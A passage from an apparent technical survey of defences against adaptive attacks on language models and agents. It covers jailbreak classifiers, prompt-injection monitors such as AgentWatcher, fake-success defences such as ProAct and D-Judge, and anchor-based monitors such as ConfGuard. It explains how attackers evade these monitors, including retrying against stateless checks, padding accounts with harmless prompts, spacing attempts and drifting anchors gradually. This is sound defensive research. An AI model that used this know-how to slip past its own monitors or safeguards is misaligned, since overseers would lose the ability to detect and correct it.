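The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. In an estimated 1,736 hours, no red-teamer found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

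Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 2025 system's 0.38%. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new architecture. At 0.05%, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse 500, some of them correctly.

The published design keeps no record of a user's earlier conversations, so an attacker who fails can start again. The only protection against repeated attempts is the low success rate of each one.

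### AgentWatcher

For an agent, the attacker's text may be one sentence in a long pile of emails and web pages, and detectors get worse as the pile grows. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, narrow the search by asking which text led to the action the agent is about to take. They compute the average attention weight, Attn(j), between the j-th token the agent has read and the tokens of its proposed action. They then score every run of ten tokens:

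$$S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\mathrm{Attn}(i+k)$$

AgentWatcher takes the highest-scoring run of tokens with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, and repeats this until it has three separate passages, at most 630 tokens in all. A small language model reads these passages alongside the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. One rule says that an instruction the task requires is not an injection. The model explains its decision and quotes any injection it finds. AgentWatcher trains this model with GRPO. When an injection is present, the reward depends on how closely the quotation matches the planted text, so a correct alarm that quotes the wrong passage gets no reward.

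On AgentDojo's standard attacks, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%. This is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who learns. In the same test, the detectors PIGuard and PromptGuard let only 6% to 13% of attacks succeed, yet the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues beat both most of the time.

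Wang and colleagues tested their monitor, AgentWatcher, against adaptive attacks on a code-completion task. Two automated attackers rewrote their injections using responses from both the target and the monitor. They succeeded 55% and 60% of the time with no defence, and 6% and 8% with AgentWatcher. Hand-written text aimed at the monitor succeeded 9% of the time. These are good results, but neither automated attacker used reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks remain very hard to resist.

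Some false alarms may be unavoidable. In one test, the user wanted to buy pencils, and an acquaintance had emailed to ask the user to buy her a light bulb through her own account. The monitor classified the email as an injection. The email was harmless, but it mentioned an unrelated purchase and contained a password, as a real injection might. A monitor can hardly tell the two apart without information about whether the user trusts the sender.

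### Retrying against a monitor with no memory

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) measured how far an attacker gets by trying again. In a simulated company network, software raises security alerts and a language model decides which ones a human analyst needs to see. The model reads up to 25 of the events behind an alert and answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A "benign" verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert.

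The attacker is also a language model. It can write only in fields that a real intruder would control, such as a program's name or the reason given for an access request. It receives only the verdict, then tries again, much like a decision-based attack on a classifier.

Gemini 3.1 flash-lite wrongly closed 19 of the 46 attack cases before the attacker did anything. The percentages below are shares of the remaining cases.

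| Triage model | Cases attacked | Closed at first attempt | Within four | Within eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Flash-lite with harness | 27 | – | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 24 | 17% | 17% | – |
| Gemini 4 with harness | 24 | – | 8% | – |

The *harness* is a fixed policy that lets the model close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. It roughly halved the attacker's success but didn't eliminate it. Without the harness, flash-lite closed 34 of the 46 real attacks, more than half of them with no help from the attacker.

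The successful texts were plausible explanations of the activity. Fixed texts that ordered the model to call an alert benign almost never worked. Instructing a model to treat everything it reads as data therefore gives limited protection, because false data can still mislead it.

Most attempts failed, with Flash-lite labelling 85% of them "malicious" and Gemini 4 labelling 81%. Canale points out that such noisy probing is itself a sign of an attack, but the experiment didn't use that sign because the model judged every attempt as if it were the first. If the first failed attempt had sent the case permanently to an analyst, the attacker would have succeeded only where its first attempt worked, in about 6 of the 27 cases instead of 15. In a public chatbot, the same rule would punish everyone who rewords a refused question.

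Canale also tested the attacker against a complete pipeline that sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed two of the targeted alerts, but each of those two attacks had raised another alert in a place the attacker couldn't write to. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show the value of a second signal that the attacker doesn't control.

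### Remembering the account

An attacker can also avoid refusals altogether. In a *decomposition attack*, the attacker splits a harmful task into questions that look innocent, puts them to a strong model, and has a weaker model with no safeguards assemble the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested this on 50 multiple-choice biology questions chosen to be too hard for weak models and to be refused by well-guarded ones. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition to 50.6%.

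The team measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one; guessing scores 0.5. Applied to one prompt at a time, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed questions. Training it on examples of the same kinds of attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

An account's history gives a monitor more evidence than a single prompt, but a monitor that reads only the latest messages is easy to defeat, because an attacker can bury harmful questions under harmless ones. Brown and colleagues therefore keep each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and have a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC for decomposition attacks rose from 0.71 when the model judged single prompts to 0.86 when it judged users. The fine-tuned Llama Guard improved much less, from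 0.76 to 0.79, so a history seems to help only if the judge can reason about it.

Padding an attack with harmless prompts still weakens the monitor. Suppose an account has sent 400 prompts, 8 of which belong to an attack. At least 22 of the 30 stored prompts are harmless, and they are the most suspicious-looking of the account's harmless prompts. An honest user's buffer also contains prompts like these. In the experiments, padding considerably raised false alarms for every judge tested.

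### Linking accounts

All of this assumes that the provider can trace an attacker's queries to one stable account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) drops that assumption. In its case study, attackers evaded standard monitors by dividing a harmful task among many agent sessions and user accounts. The paper's monitor examines many conversations at once, in real time. It was tested on attacks hidden in a large volume of simulated traffic from harmless coding agents.

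Canale's simulated network offers some measurements of what linking is worth, although its attackers are network intruders and not chatbot users. Each person, device or service has a risk score r. When a detector reports something suspicious with weight w, the score becomes

$$r\leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

and part of the weight also passes to linked identities. Detectors that go off constantly get less weight. At a budget of ten false alarms a day, linking raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% among those that crossed several systems. Among attacks confined to one system the gain was only three points. Linking also depends on good records. Without the inventory that ties devices to their owners, false alarms rose by 64%.

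### How long to remember

Canale's risk scores halve every six hours, and an alert normally requires a score of 0.7 and at least two distinct signals. Suppose each suspicious attempt has a weight of 0.3. Four attempts in quick succession raise the score to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, above the 0.7 threshold. At one attempt a day, the score falls to a sixteenth of its value between attempts and never exceeds 0.32, so an attacker can continue indefinitely without triggering an alert.

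Giving a monitor a longer memory to catch slow attacks can make it worse at finding attacks overall. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120, because harmless anomalies accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. The share of attacks found within the ten-alarm budget fell from 56% to 33%. Slow attacks probably need a separate detector with its own threshold.

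Storage is a minor expense by comparison, since 30 prompts per user take up very little space. Privacy is a larger concern. Blacklight can store salted hashes that reveal almost nothing about a picture, but a language model can't judge intent from hashes, so the provider has to keep readable text or something close to it. A buffer of someone's most suspicious prompts is also likely to contain their most sensitive ones, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses or a victim's questions about stalking. Linking accounts reduces privacy further, because it connects identities that people may have had good reasons to keep apart. A shorter memory would protect honest users from both risks, but it would miss attackers who spread out their attempts.

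Delay limits how often a monitor can run. A linear probe adds almost none, but AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check, so Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands. In Canale's pipeline, flash-lite takes 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 takes 6.1, which is tolerable because earlier stages reduce some 420,000 events a day to 85 alerts. With selective checking, however, the slower monitor never checks an attack that the faster stage misses.

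### Updating the monitor from a few attacks

A developer can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit how long each one works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach. When the developer observes a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variants of it aimed at different harmful goals. The developer then trains the input classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.

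The team tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three target models. Given one example of each strategy and 1,000 generated variants per strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions of the strategies, the factor was more than 15. Attacks of both sorts succeeded 1.3% of the time on average when the method used the variants, and 12% when it did not. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

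But the researchers had chosen the modified attacks in advance, so nobody was searching for weaknesses in the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues note that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards and that no single success does serious harm, so rapid response is better suited to blocking spam than to blocking requests for help with weapons.

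Later systems automate more of the cycle. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that flags prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. The classifier needed a median of two training updates to reach its best performance on a new attack. It took longer on encoded prompts and often ended up blocking fewer of them. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier continuously against an attacker that keeps developing new strategies, and reports that the classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks.

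*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a system in commercial use. Staff at the security company Sangfor confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps the prompts that the current classifier misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of the rest. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-writing models handled poorly.

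Each update retrains the classifier from the beginning on everything collected so far, which guards against the cycling that can occur when a defender trains only against the latest attack. The classifier's score on the first new threat was 96.7 out of 100 just after that update and 96.2 five updates later. (The score is F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.)

Noticing a new threat can be the hardest part of stopping it. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation, and it never adapted to either because the prompts looked like ordinary traffic. Their own system also searches for clusters of prompts whose meaning is far from the training data, but people review a cluster only if it contains at least 30 prompts. They require a person to confirm threats because an attacker who could trigger updates automatically might poison the classifier. The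 system currently handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't learn from an attack that unfolds over a long conversation.

The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time needed to discover the threat. An attacker like Canale's, which stops after eight attempts, would normally have succeeded or given up long before the update arrived, so rapid response mainly protects against people who copy the attack afterwards.

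## What does an attacker lose when its feedback is reduced or falsified?

A defender who can't identify an attacker's queries can still reduce the information the attacker gets from each one. The defender can hide the target's confidence values, add noise to them, make success very rare, or return harmless replies that look like successes.

### How much one answer can reveal

Information theory measures an answer in *bits*. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when one of them is more likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides on average

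$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when half of all attempts succeed, 0.08 bits when one in 100 succeeds, and 0.011 bits when one in 1,000 does. A rare success is very informative when it comes, but nearly every answer is a failure that the attacker already expected.

The limited information in each answer sets a minimum number of queries. If a defence has a secret setting with a million equally likely values, the attacker needs log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits of information to identify the right one. With yes-or-no answers, that takes at least 20 queries if half of them succeed and at least about 250 if one in 100 does, however the attacker chooses them.

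Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied this reasoning to language models. Let T be the attack's outcome and Z everything the attacker sees in one reply. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. To keep the chance of failure below $p_{\text{fail}}$, they argue, the attacker needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log_2(1/p_{\text{fail}})}{I(Z;T)}$$

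queries. Halving the information therefore doubles the number of queries.

The formula can't be a strict minimum in every case. Suppose the attacker wants to know which of two equally likely filters a service is running, and a single query always reveals it. That query carries one bit, and the attacker needs no others, but with $p_{\text{fail}}$ at 0.001 the formula gives a minimum of ten. It is safer to read the formula as a scaling law, in which the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information in each.

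The experiments support that reading. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models in three ways: extracting hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. If queries are inversely proportional to information, a log-log plot of the two has a slope of −1. Attacks that adapted to the replies had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra information hardly helped them.

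In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, an adaptive attacker needed about 1,000 queries when it saw only the model's answer, about 100 when it also saw the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and a few dozen when it saw the model's full reasoning. These figures are rough, because attacks stopped at 2,000 queries and the paper says in one place that the extra signals cut the number of queries tenfold, and in another by up to a hundredfold. The test for a jailbreak was also lenient, requiring only that a moderation tool flag the reply as harmful. Still, the results suggest that a developer can slow outside attackers considerably by hiding reasoning and probabilities. They also suggest why OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser, which sees the agent's full reasoning, has such an advantage over outsiders.

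### Hiding the scores

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) provides the classic measurement for image classifiers. It reports attacks on one ImageNet classifier under three levels of disclosure, each aiming to produce a particular wrong label. The last column shows the cost of the queries at a price the paper quotes for a commercial image service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500.

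| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

Hiding every score multiplied the number of queries the attack needed by more than 200. Showing only the top class's probability multiplied it by about four, and hiding that probability too multiplied it by another 54.

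The attack still succeeded because an attacker can estimate a substitute for the missing score, though each estimate takes many queries. The attacker starts with a picture that already has the desired wrong label, sends many copies with random noise added, and counts how many keep the label. If 40 of 50 copies keep it, the substitute score is 0.8. The sampling error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.06, so 50 copies are too few to reliably detect an improvement of 0.03, and halving the error takes four times as many copies.

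Later attacks need far fewer queries to make such measurements. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced a label-only method for attackers limited to fewer than 1,000 queries, which NIST now considers typical with or without scores. Attackers who see only labels are still at some disadvantage, since the label-only attack HopSkipJump generally did worse than the score-based Square Attack in tests by Domico and colleagues. Hiding scores also hurts honest customers, who may use them to decide which pictures a person should check.

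### Adding randomness

A service can shift each confidence value by a small random amount instead of hiding it, but an attacker can average this noise away. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the attacker wants to confirm that a change to a picture lowered the target's confidence from 0.90 to 0.87. If it collects n answers for each version of the picture, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05√(2/n). The attacker needs about 22 answers per version for the drop of 0.03 to be twice the standard error. This makes the attack some 20 times slower, and the repeated pictures would make it much easier for a stateful monitor to detect.

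*Noise as a Double-Edged Sword* (Bakos, Madani and Davoudi, 2024) tested a kind of noise that averaging cannot remove. The defence reported the true confidence in the top answer, then divided the remaining probability among the other classes at random. The attacker was a policy trained with PPO to alter small pictures of traffic signs, one pixel at a time, up to a limit of 32 pixels. In separate runs, it received the label alone, the label with its confidence, the true confidence for every class, or the defence's randomised output.

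The attacker's success rates in the four conditions ended within one or two percentage points of each other. Averaged over all of training, the attacker succeeded about 74% of the time against one classifier, ResNet18, and 73% and 83% against two others. Accurate confidence values helped it early in training, so hiding or scrambling them delayed the attacker somewhat but gave little lasting protection.

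For a few signs, the noise seemed to help the attacker. In seven of the 129 combinations of three classifiers and 43 kinds of sign, the attacker did best with randomised values. The largest effect was for one sign with the small classifier MobileNetV2, where the success rate was 16 or 17 percentage points higher than with accurate confidence values and up to 30 points higher than with the label alone.

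Bakos and colleagues generated the random values independently of the true ones, so the randomised answer contained exactly the same information as the label with its confidence. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the attacker used the randomness as an additional source of information. Any real benefit must have come from the effect of noise on learning. A policy whose inputs vary from one query to the next also varies its actions, so it explores more and is less likely to settle early on a mediocre strategy. Noise can also keep a network from relying on accidental details of its inputs.

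Chance could also explain the smaller effects, since the team appears to have trained each attacker only once. Against DenseNet121, the attacker did best with the label alone for 10 of the 43 signs, which would be strange if differences of a point or two were reliable.

The experiment also left the reward accurate. The attacker lost a point for each pixel it changed, gained ten for fooling the classifier and lost ten for failing, and the label always correctly showed whether it had succeeded. An attacker with an accurate reward needs the confidence values less, so these results don't show what happens when the defender falsifies the outcome.

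### When almost every attempt fails

A strong defence reduces feedback even if it hides nothing from the attacker, because few attempts succeed and GRPO gives the attacker no training signal from groups in which every attempt fails.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection this gives against prompt injection. Its main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model trained to ignore injected instructions. The attacker went through 100 training cases ten times, writing a group of 15 injections for each case on each pass, for a total of 1,000 groups and 15,000 queries. At a constant success rate of one in 1,000, about 985 of the groups would contain no success.

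Standard GRPO's average reward stayed close to zero against this target. The attacker reinforced the few texts that worked, so its attempts became increasingly similar. Once all the attempts in a group are nearly identical, they usually fail together, and the attacker stops finding new attacks that work. After training, a single attempt succeeded 5% of the time across 13 benchmarks, about the same as fixed attack texts (4% to 7%).

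A different training method then raised the average ASR@1 from 5% to 87% and the ASR@10 from 13% to nearly 100%, with the same number of queries and the same yes-or-no reward. The attacker had trained on only one of the 13 benchmarks, so most of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The target's rare failures had evidently contained enough information for an effective attack, which the standard method had wasted.

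The comparison also includes the queries used in training. Three search attacks used an average of 44 to 114 queries on each test case and succeeded 11% to 21% of the time. The trained attacker used ten per case after 15,000 training queries, so its total matched theirs after roughly 140 to 440 cases. For Domico and colleagues' image attacker, the rough estimates of this point were in the thousands of images.

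The result was weaker for agents, where the attacker must get a whole sequence of actions right. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, the ASR@1 was 24% and the ASR@10 was 38%, while the best fixed text succeeded 2% of the time. More varied training raised the ASR@1 to 52% and the ASR@10 to 75%.

Yin, Geng and colleagues also tested seven defences added to another small model, Qwen3-4B. Utility is the share of tasks that the model completed correctly when nobody was attacking it.

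| Defence | Utility | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's instruction) | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Instructional (warns the model) | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor (removes injections) | 74% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 66% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter (removes suspicious text) | 63% | 49% | 71% |
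| DataSentinel (detector) | 55% | 52% | 63% |

Only DataFilter and DataSentinel came close to halving the success rate of single attempts. They reduced utility by 11 and 19 points, respectively, probably because they remove or block a lot of legitimate text along with the injections. The target models are far smaller than current commercial models, so these success rates are weak evidence about commercial models.

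Making success rare also gives limited protection against luck. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once without learning anything. If one success is enough to do serious harm, the defender also needs to limit the number of attempts.

### Faking success

An attacker can learn from truthful refusals which prompts to abandon. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites its prompt after each failure. Among PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter, 12% succeeded at the first step, 14% at the second and 44% at the fourth. If the attacker had merely been retrying with the same chance each time, there would have been fewer first successes at each later step.

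Their defence, ProAct, replaces refusals with fake successes. When the target refuses a request, one model summarises the topic, and a second uses the summary to write a harmless text that looks like a forbidden answer, such as a meaningless string of symbols presented as encoded instructions. A third model stands in for the attacker's judge, and the second model revises the text until the third accepts it or the attempts run out. If the fake works, the attacker records a success and stops searching. The image monitor of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did the opposite by making promising queries look like failures.

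The results varied widely. TAP, DAGR and X-Teaming are other automated jailbreak attacks, and X-Teaming spreads its request over a conversation.

| Attack and benchmark | Target | ASR without ProAct | ASR with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, AdvBench | Qwen-7B | 94% | 0% |
| PAIR, HarmBench | Qwen-7B | 57% | 3% |
| X-Teaming, HarmBench | GPT-OSS | 100% | 9% |
| DAGR, AIR-Bench | GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 39% |
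| X-Teaming, HarmBench | GPT-5-mini | 54% | 29% |
| X-Teaming, AIR-Bench | Llama-8B | 95% | 74% |

With ProAct, the attack success rate was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations of attack, target and benchmark, although 18 of those 48 were already below 5% without it. Much of the variation probably arises because ProAct acts only after a refusal. A direct request for forbidden material usually triggers a refusal early. The opening questions of an X-Teaming conversation look innocent, so a weakly guarded target may never refuse.

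More triggers can help. When Zhao and colleagues also let an output filter trigger the fakes, X-Teaming succeeded at most 2% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini, but DAGR still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *D-Judge*. When they ran five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o, ProAct reduced the average success rate only from 58.3% to 42.4%. Their own defence, D-Judge, rewrites every reply, not just refusals, to sound more harmful while keeping its meaning. A second model rejects rewrites that change the meaning. This defence cut the average success rate to 8.6%.

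D-Judge works without blocking harmful answers, because these attacks use a judge model's score to decide whether they are making progress and when to stop. If a harmless reply gets a top score, the attacker stops with nothing useful, and if the score is only moderately high, the attacker builds its next question on the wrong reply.

### Attackers with better judges

A fake success helps the defender only if the attacker believes it. Suppose one attempt in 100 really succeeds, the defender fakes success on half of the failures, and the attacker's judge always recognises a real success. How much the attacker learns then depends on how many of the fakes the judge recognises.

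| Fakes that the judge recognises | Apparent successes that are real | Information per query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.010 bits |
| 90% | 17% | 0.042 bits |
| 99% | 67% | 0.067 bits |
| All | 100% | 0.081 bits |

The attacker gets about an eighth of the information it would get from truthful answers if the judge recognises none of the faked successes, and half if the judge recognises 90% of them. Faking success therefore depends on fooling the judge nearly every time.

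In most of the ProAct experiments, GPT-4.1-mini served both as the attacker's judge and as the defender's stand-in for that judge, which favours the defence. Zhao and colleagues also had a stronger judge, GPT-5, rate 100 of the fakes. It gave them 4.52 out of 5 for compliance with the harmful request, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 scored only finished texts, and they report no attacks that used it as the judge.

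Gong and colleagues ran full attacks with stronger judges, using X-Teaming. D-Judge reduced the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with GPT-5.4. An attacker can also regain some of its lost success by ignoring top scores and continuing to search. In the main test, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 73.0% to 17.0%, but the rate rose to 30.8% when the attacker did this.

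Warning the judge that a defender might have rewritten the replies left the success rate unchanged at 17.0%. Specific clues may help more than a general warning. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of an AI agent that looks for security holes in computer systems. The agent correctly identified honeypots, decoy systems built to attract attackers, 19% of the time without help and 97% of the time when its prompt listed signs to look for. A defence that always fakes success in the same style could become just as recognisable.

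Judges also disagree when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges scored the same replies, and the resulting success rates differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed about whether a reply that had the structure of an attack but not its harmful content should count as a success. A fake success is similar to such a reply. The drop in success rate that a defence causes is therefore more trustworthy than the rate itself.

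Some attackers can check a result without a judge, for example by seeing whether stolen data is real or whether a payment arrives. To fool such an attacker, the defender has to provide something that works. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a web defence that plants false clues in an application and sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy, where their exploits succeed. With the planted clues alone, an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real system in 5 of 40 tasks, down from 26. The remaining risk comes from requests that reach the real system before the defence has confirmed an attack.

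The jailbreak attackers in these tests rewrote their prompts but were not trained with reinforcement learning during the attack. In principle, fake successes should do more damage to an attacker that is trained this way. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight really succeeds and the defender fakes four more successes. With truthful feedback, GRPO gives the real success an advantage of 2.65. With the fakes, all five apparent successes get an advantage of 0.77, so training mostly reinforces texts that trigger fakes. An attacker could avoid this by training on another model and sending only finished prompts. Gong and colleagues concede that D-Judge would be unlikely to stop attacks prepared this way.

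### What honest users receive

Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct has no effect on usefulness, because two models scored exactly the same with and without ProAct on a benchmark of harmless instructions. But ProAct replaces only refusals, and a model has little reason to refuse such instructions. The benchmark therefore can't show how ProAct affects people whose legitimate questions the model wrongly refuses.

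An honest user whose request is wrongly flagged would receive a convincing fake instead of a refusal. A nurse who asks how much of a drug is dangerous can look elsewhere after a refusal, but might act on a fake answer that appears complete. A security researcher might report a jailbreak that never happened. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final classifier system. At that rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would send up to 500 fakes daily, an unknown share of them to honest users.

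D-Judge rewrites every reply, so it affects ordinary users as well as attackers. GPT-4's average score on a test of general conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and its writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. A language model gave those scores, and D-Judge is trained to influence such judges, so the true loss may be smaller. Accuracy on a stricter test of following instructions hardly changed. Neither test measures how people react to harmless answers that sound more dangerous than they are.

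A vague answer is a milder form of misdirection. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes keeping a reply on topic but removing any detail that someone could act on, partly to spare honest users an abrupt refusal. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses several cooperating models to delay suspected attackers and give them evasive replies. The attack success rate, averaged over seven kinds of attack, was 6% to 14%, depending on the target, compared with 11% to 26% for the best rival defence. Judges classed the final reply as misleading in 53% to 67% of the attacks. The main tests used 100 prepared conversations, so this result doesn't show that an attacker believed the replies.

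The harm to honest users also depends on how often the defender's alarms are correct. In the earlier example of a monitor that checks a million queries a day, 100 of them hostile, about 9% of alarms were correct. If the service gave a fake response to every flagged query, it would deceive about ten honest users for each attack query flagged.

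## Which limits on change and payoff can a defender impose?

Besides hiding or falsifying feedback to slow an attacker's learning, a defender can try to limit how much the attacker can change and how much it gains if the attack works. Experiments by Domico and colleagues show how much such limits matter, because their image attacker has four settings that control the size of its changes.

### How the settings affect the attack

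The distortion budget ε caps the total change to a picture. Domico and colleagues trained Max Loss policies with ε at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the success rate rose steeply with the budget. At a budget of zero, the attack would count as successful only on the 2% to 5% of pictures that the target already misclassifies.

The definition of $\ell_2$ distance helps explain the steep rise. Each action can shift a value by up to 0.05, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so a budget of ε allows (ε/0.05)² full-size shifts. The attacker can therefore shift 4 values by the full amount at a budget of 0.1, 36 at 0.3 and 100 at 0.5.

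The Min Norm version discourages large changes through a weight, c, in its reward, and sets no budget. Raising c from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered both the distortion and the success rate.

The other two settings, N and θ, control a single action. N is the number of values it alters, and θ is the most it can shift each one. The team tried N from 1 to 10 and θ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Across these combinations, the median number of queries ranged from roughly 400 to 1,400 for Max Loss and from 200 to 1,000 for Min Norm. Smaller steps take more queries: if every action shifts new values by the full θ, the attacker needs ε²/(Nθ²) actions to use up its budget. With ε at 0.3, that is about 7 actions for the team's final choice of N = 5 and θ = 0.05, but 300 for N = 3 and θ = 0.01. A larger N reduces the number of actions but gives the policy more to learn.

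N and θ limit the speed of an attack, while ε limits the total change it can make. Without ε, an attacker can still make any change given enough queries, even if θ is tiny.

Training also went better with a fixed budget than with Min Norm's penalty. The penalty combines confidence and distortion in one reward, so the policy has to learn how its action affected each. It also lets the attacker add distortion whenever the target's confidence falls enough to make up for it. With c at 0.01, the setting for CIFAR-10, adding 0.1 to the distortion reduces the reward by 0.001, and the attacker can offset that by lowering the target's confidence from 0.900 to 0.899. On unseen pictures, the average distortion of successful Min Norm attacks ranged from 0.12 to 0.42.

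### Who controls the settings

The attacker chooses all four settings. If an attack fails at ε = 0.1, nothing in the experiment stops the attacker from trying 0.5. Domico and colleagues themselves advise choosing ε and c to suit the adversary's goal.

A classifier can't enforce ε by itself, because it receives the altered picture without the original and so can't measure the change. In practice, the limit usually comes from a person who would notice that the picture looks wrong. If nobody looks at the pictures, there may be no limit. A result about ε can serve as a defence only when something outside the attacker's control supplies a reference point and rejects inputs that differ too much from it.

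### Using physics as the reference

Machines that wear out provide such a reference. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies a language-model agent that schedules industrial maintenance. A separate model reads 30 cycles of sensor data and estimates how many cycles a machine has left. The agent takes this estimate, looks up the relevant procedure in the manuals and issues a work order. An attacker can tamper with the sensor data or insert instructions into the manuals.

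Between repairs, a machine's remaining life cannot increase, and it cannot fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for the machine, adjusts them for the time that has passed, and compares the new estimate with their median. If the two are too far apart, ConfGuard sends the decision to a person.

Arunkumar and colleagues prove that an attack can avoid this check only if the shift Δ in the estimate satisfies

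$$\Delta\le m+\tau$$

where τ is the monitor's tolerance and m is the slack, the distance the honest estimate could move in the attacker's direction before crossing the anchor. Suppose the history implies that an engine has 100 cycles left, the honest estimate is 103 and the tolerance is 20. The slack is 3 in the downward direction and −3 in the upward direction. The attacker can therefore lower the estimate by at most 23 cycles or raise it by at most 17. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of the check, but it gives the operator a figure that holds even against an attacker who knows every setting.

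The tests used C-MAPSS, a standard set of simulated jet-engine data. With only a fixed range of plausible values as a check, an attacker with one chance could trigger needless urgent maintenance at 52.9% of the points where the engine was healthy. ConfGuard cut this to 4.6%. It also reduced the share of failing engines' readings that an attacker could make look healthy from 15.1% to zero. It required people to review 2.7% of honest readings. Results were weaker on harder data with six operating conditions instead of one, where an attacker could still hide 9.9% of the critical readings.

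A statistical anomaly detector did better against a fixed attack, catching every altered reading. But when the attacker optimised against its threshold, it let through false alarms on 50.4% of healthy readings. The detector's score has no physical meaning, so keeping it low doesn't limit how far an attacker can move the estimate.

#### One step or many

The bound applies to one reading at a time, but each accepted estimate joins the history that sets the next anchor, so an attacker can move the anchor gradually. An idealised attacker who did this caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy readings, and ConfGuard caught none of these attacks before they did harm. Here τ, like θ in the image attack, limits only how fast the attack proceeds.

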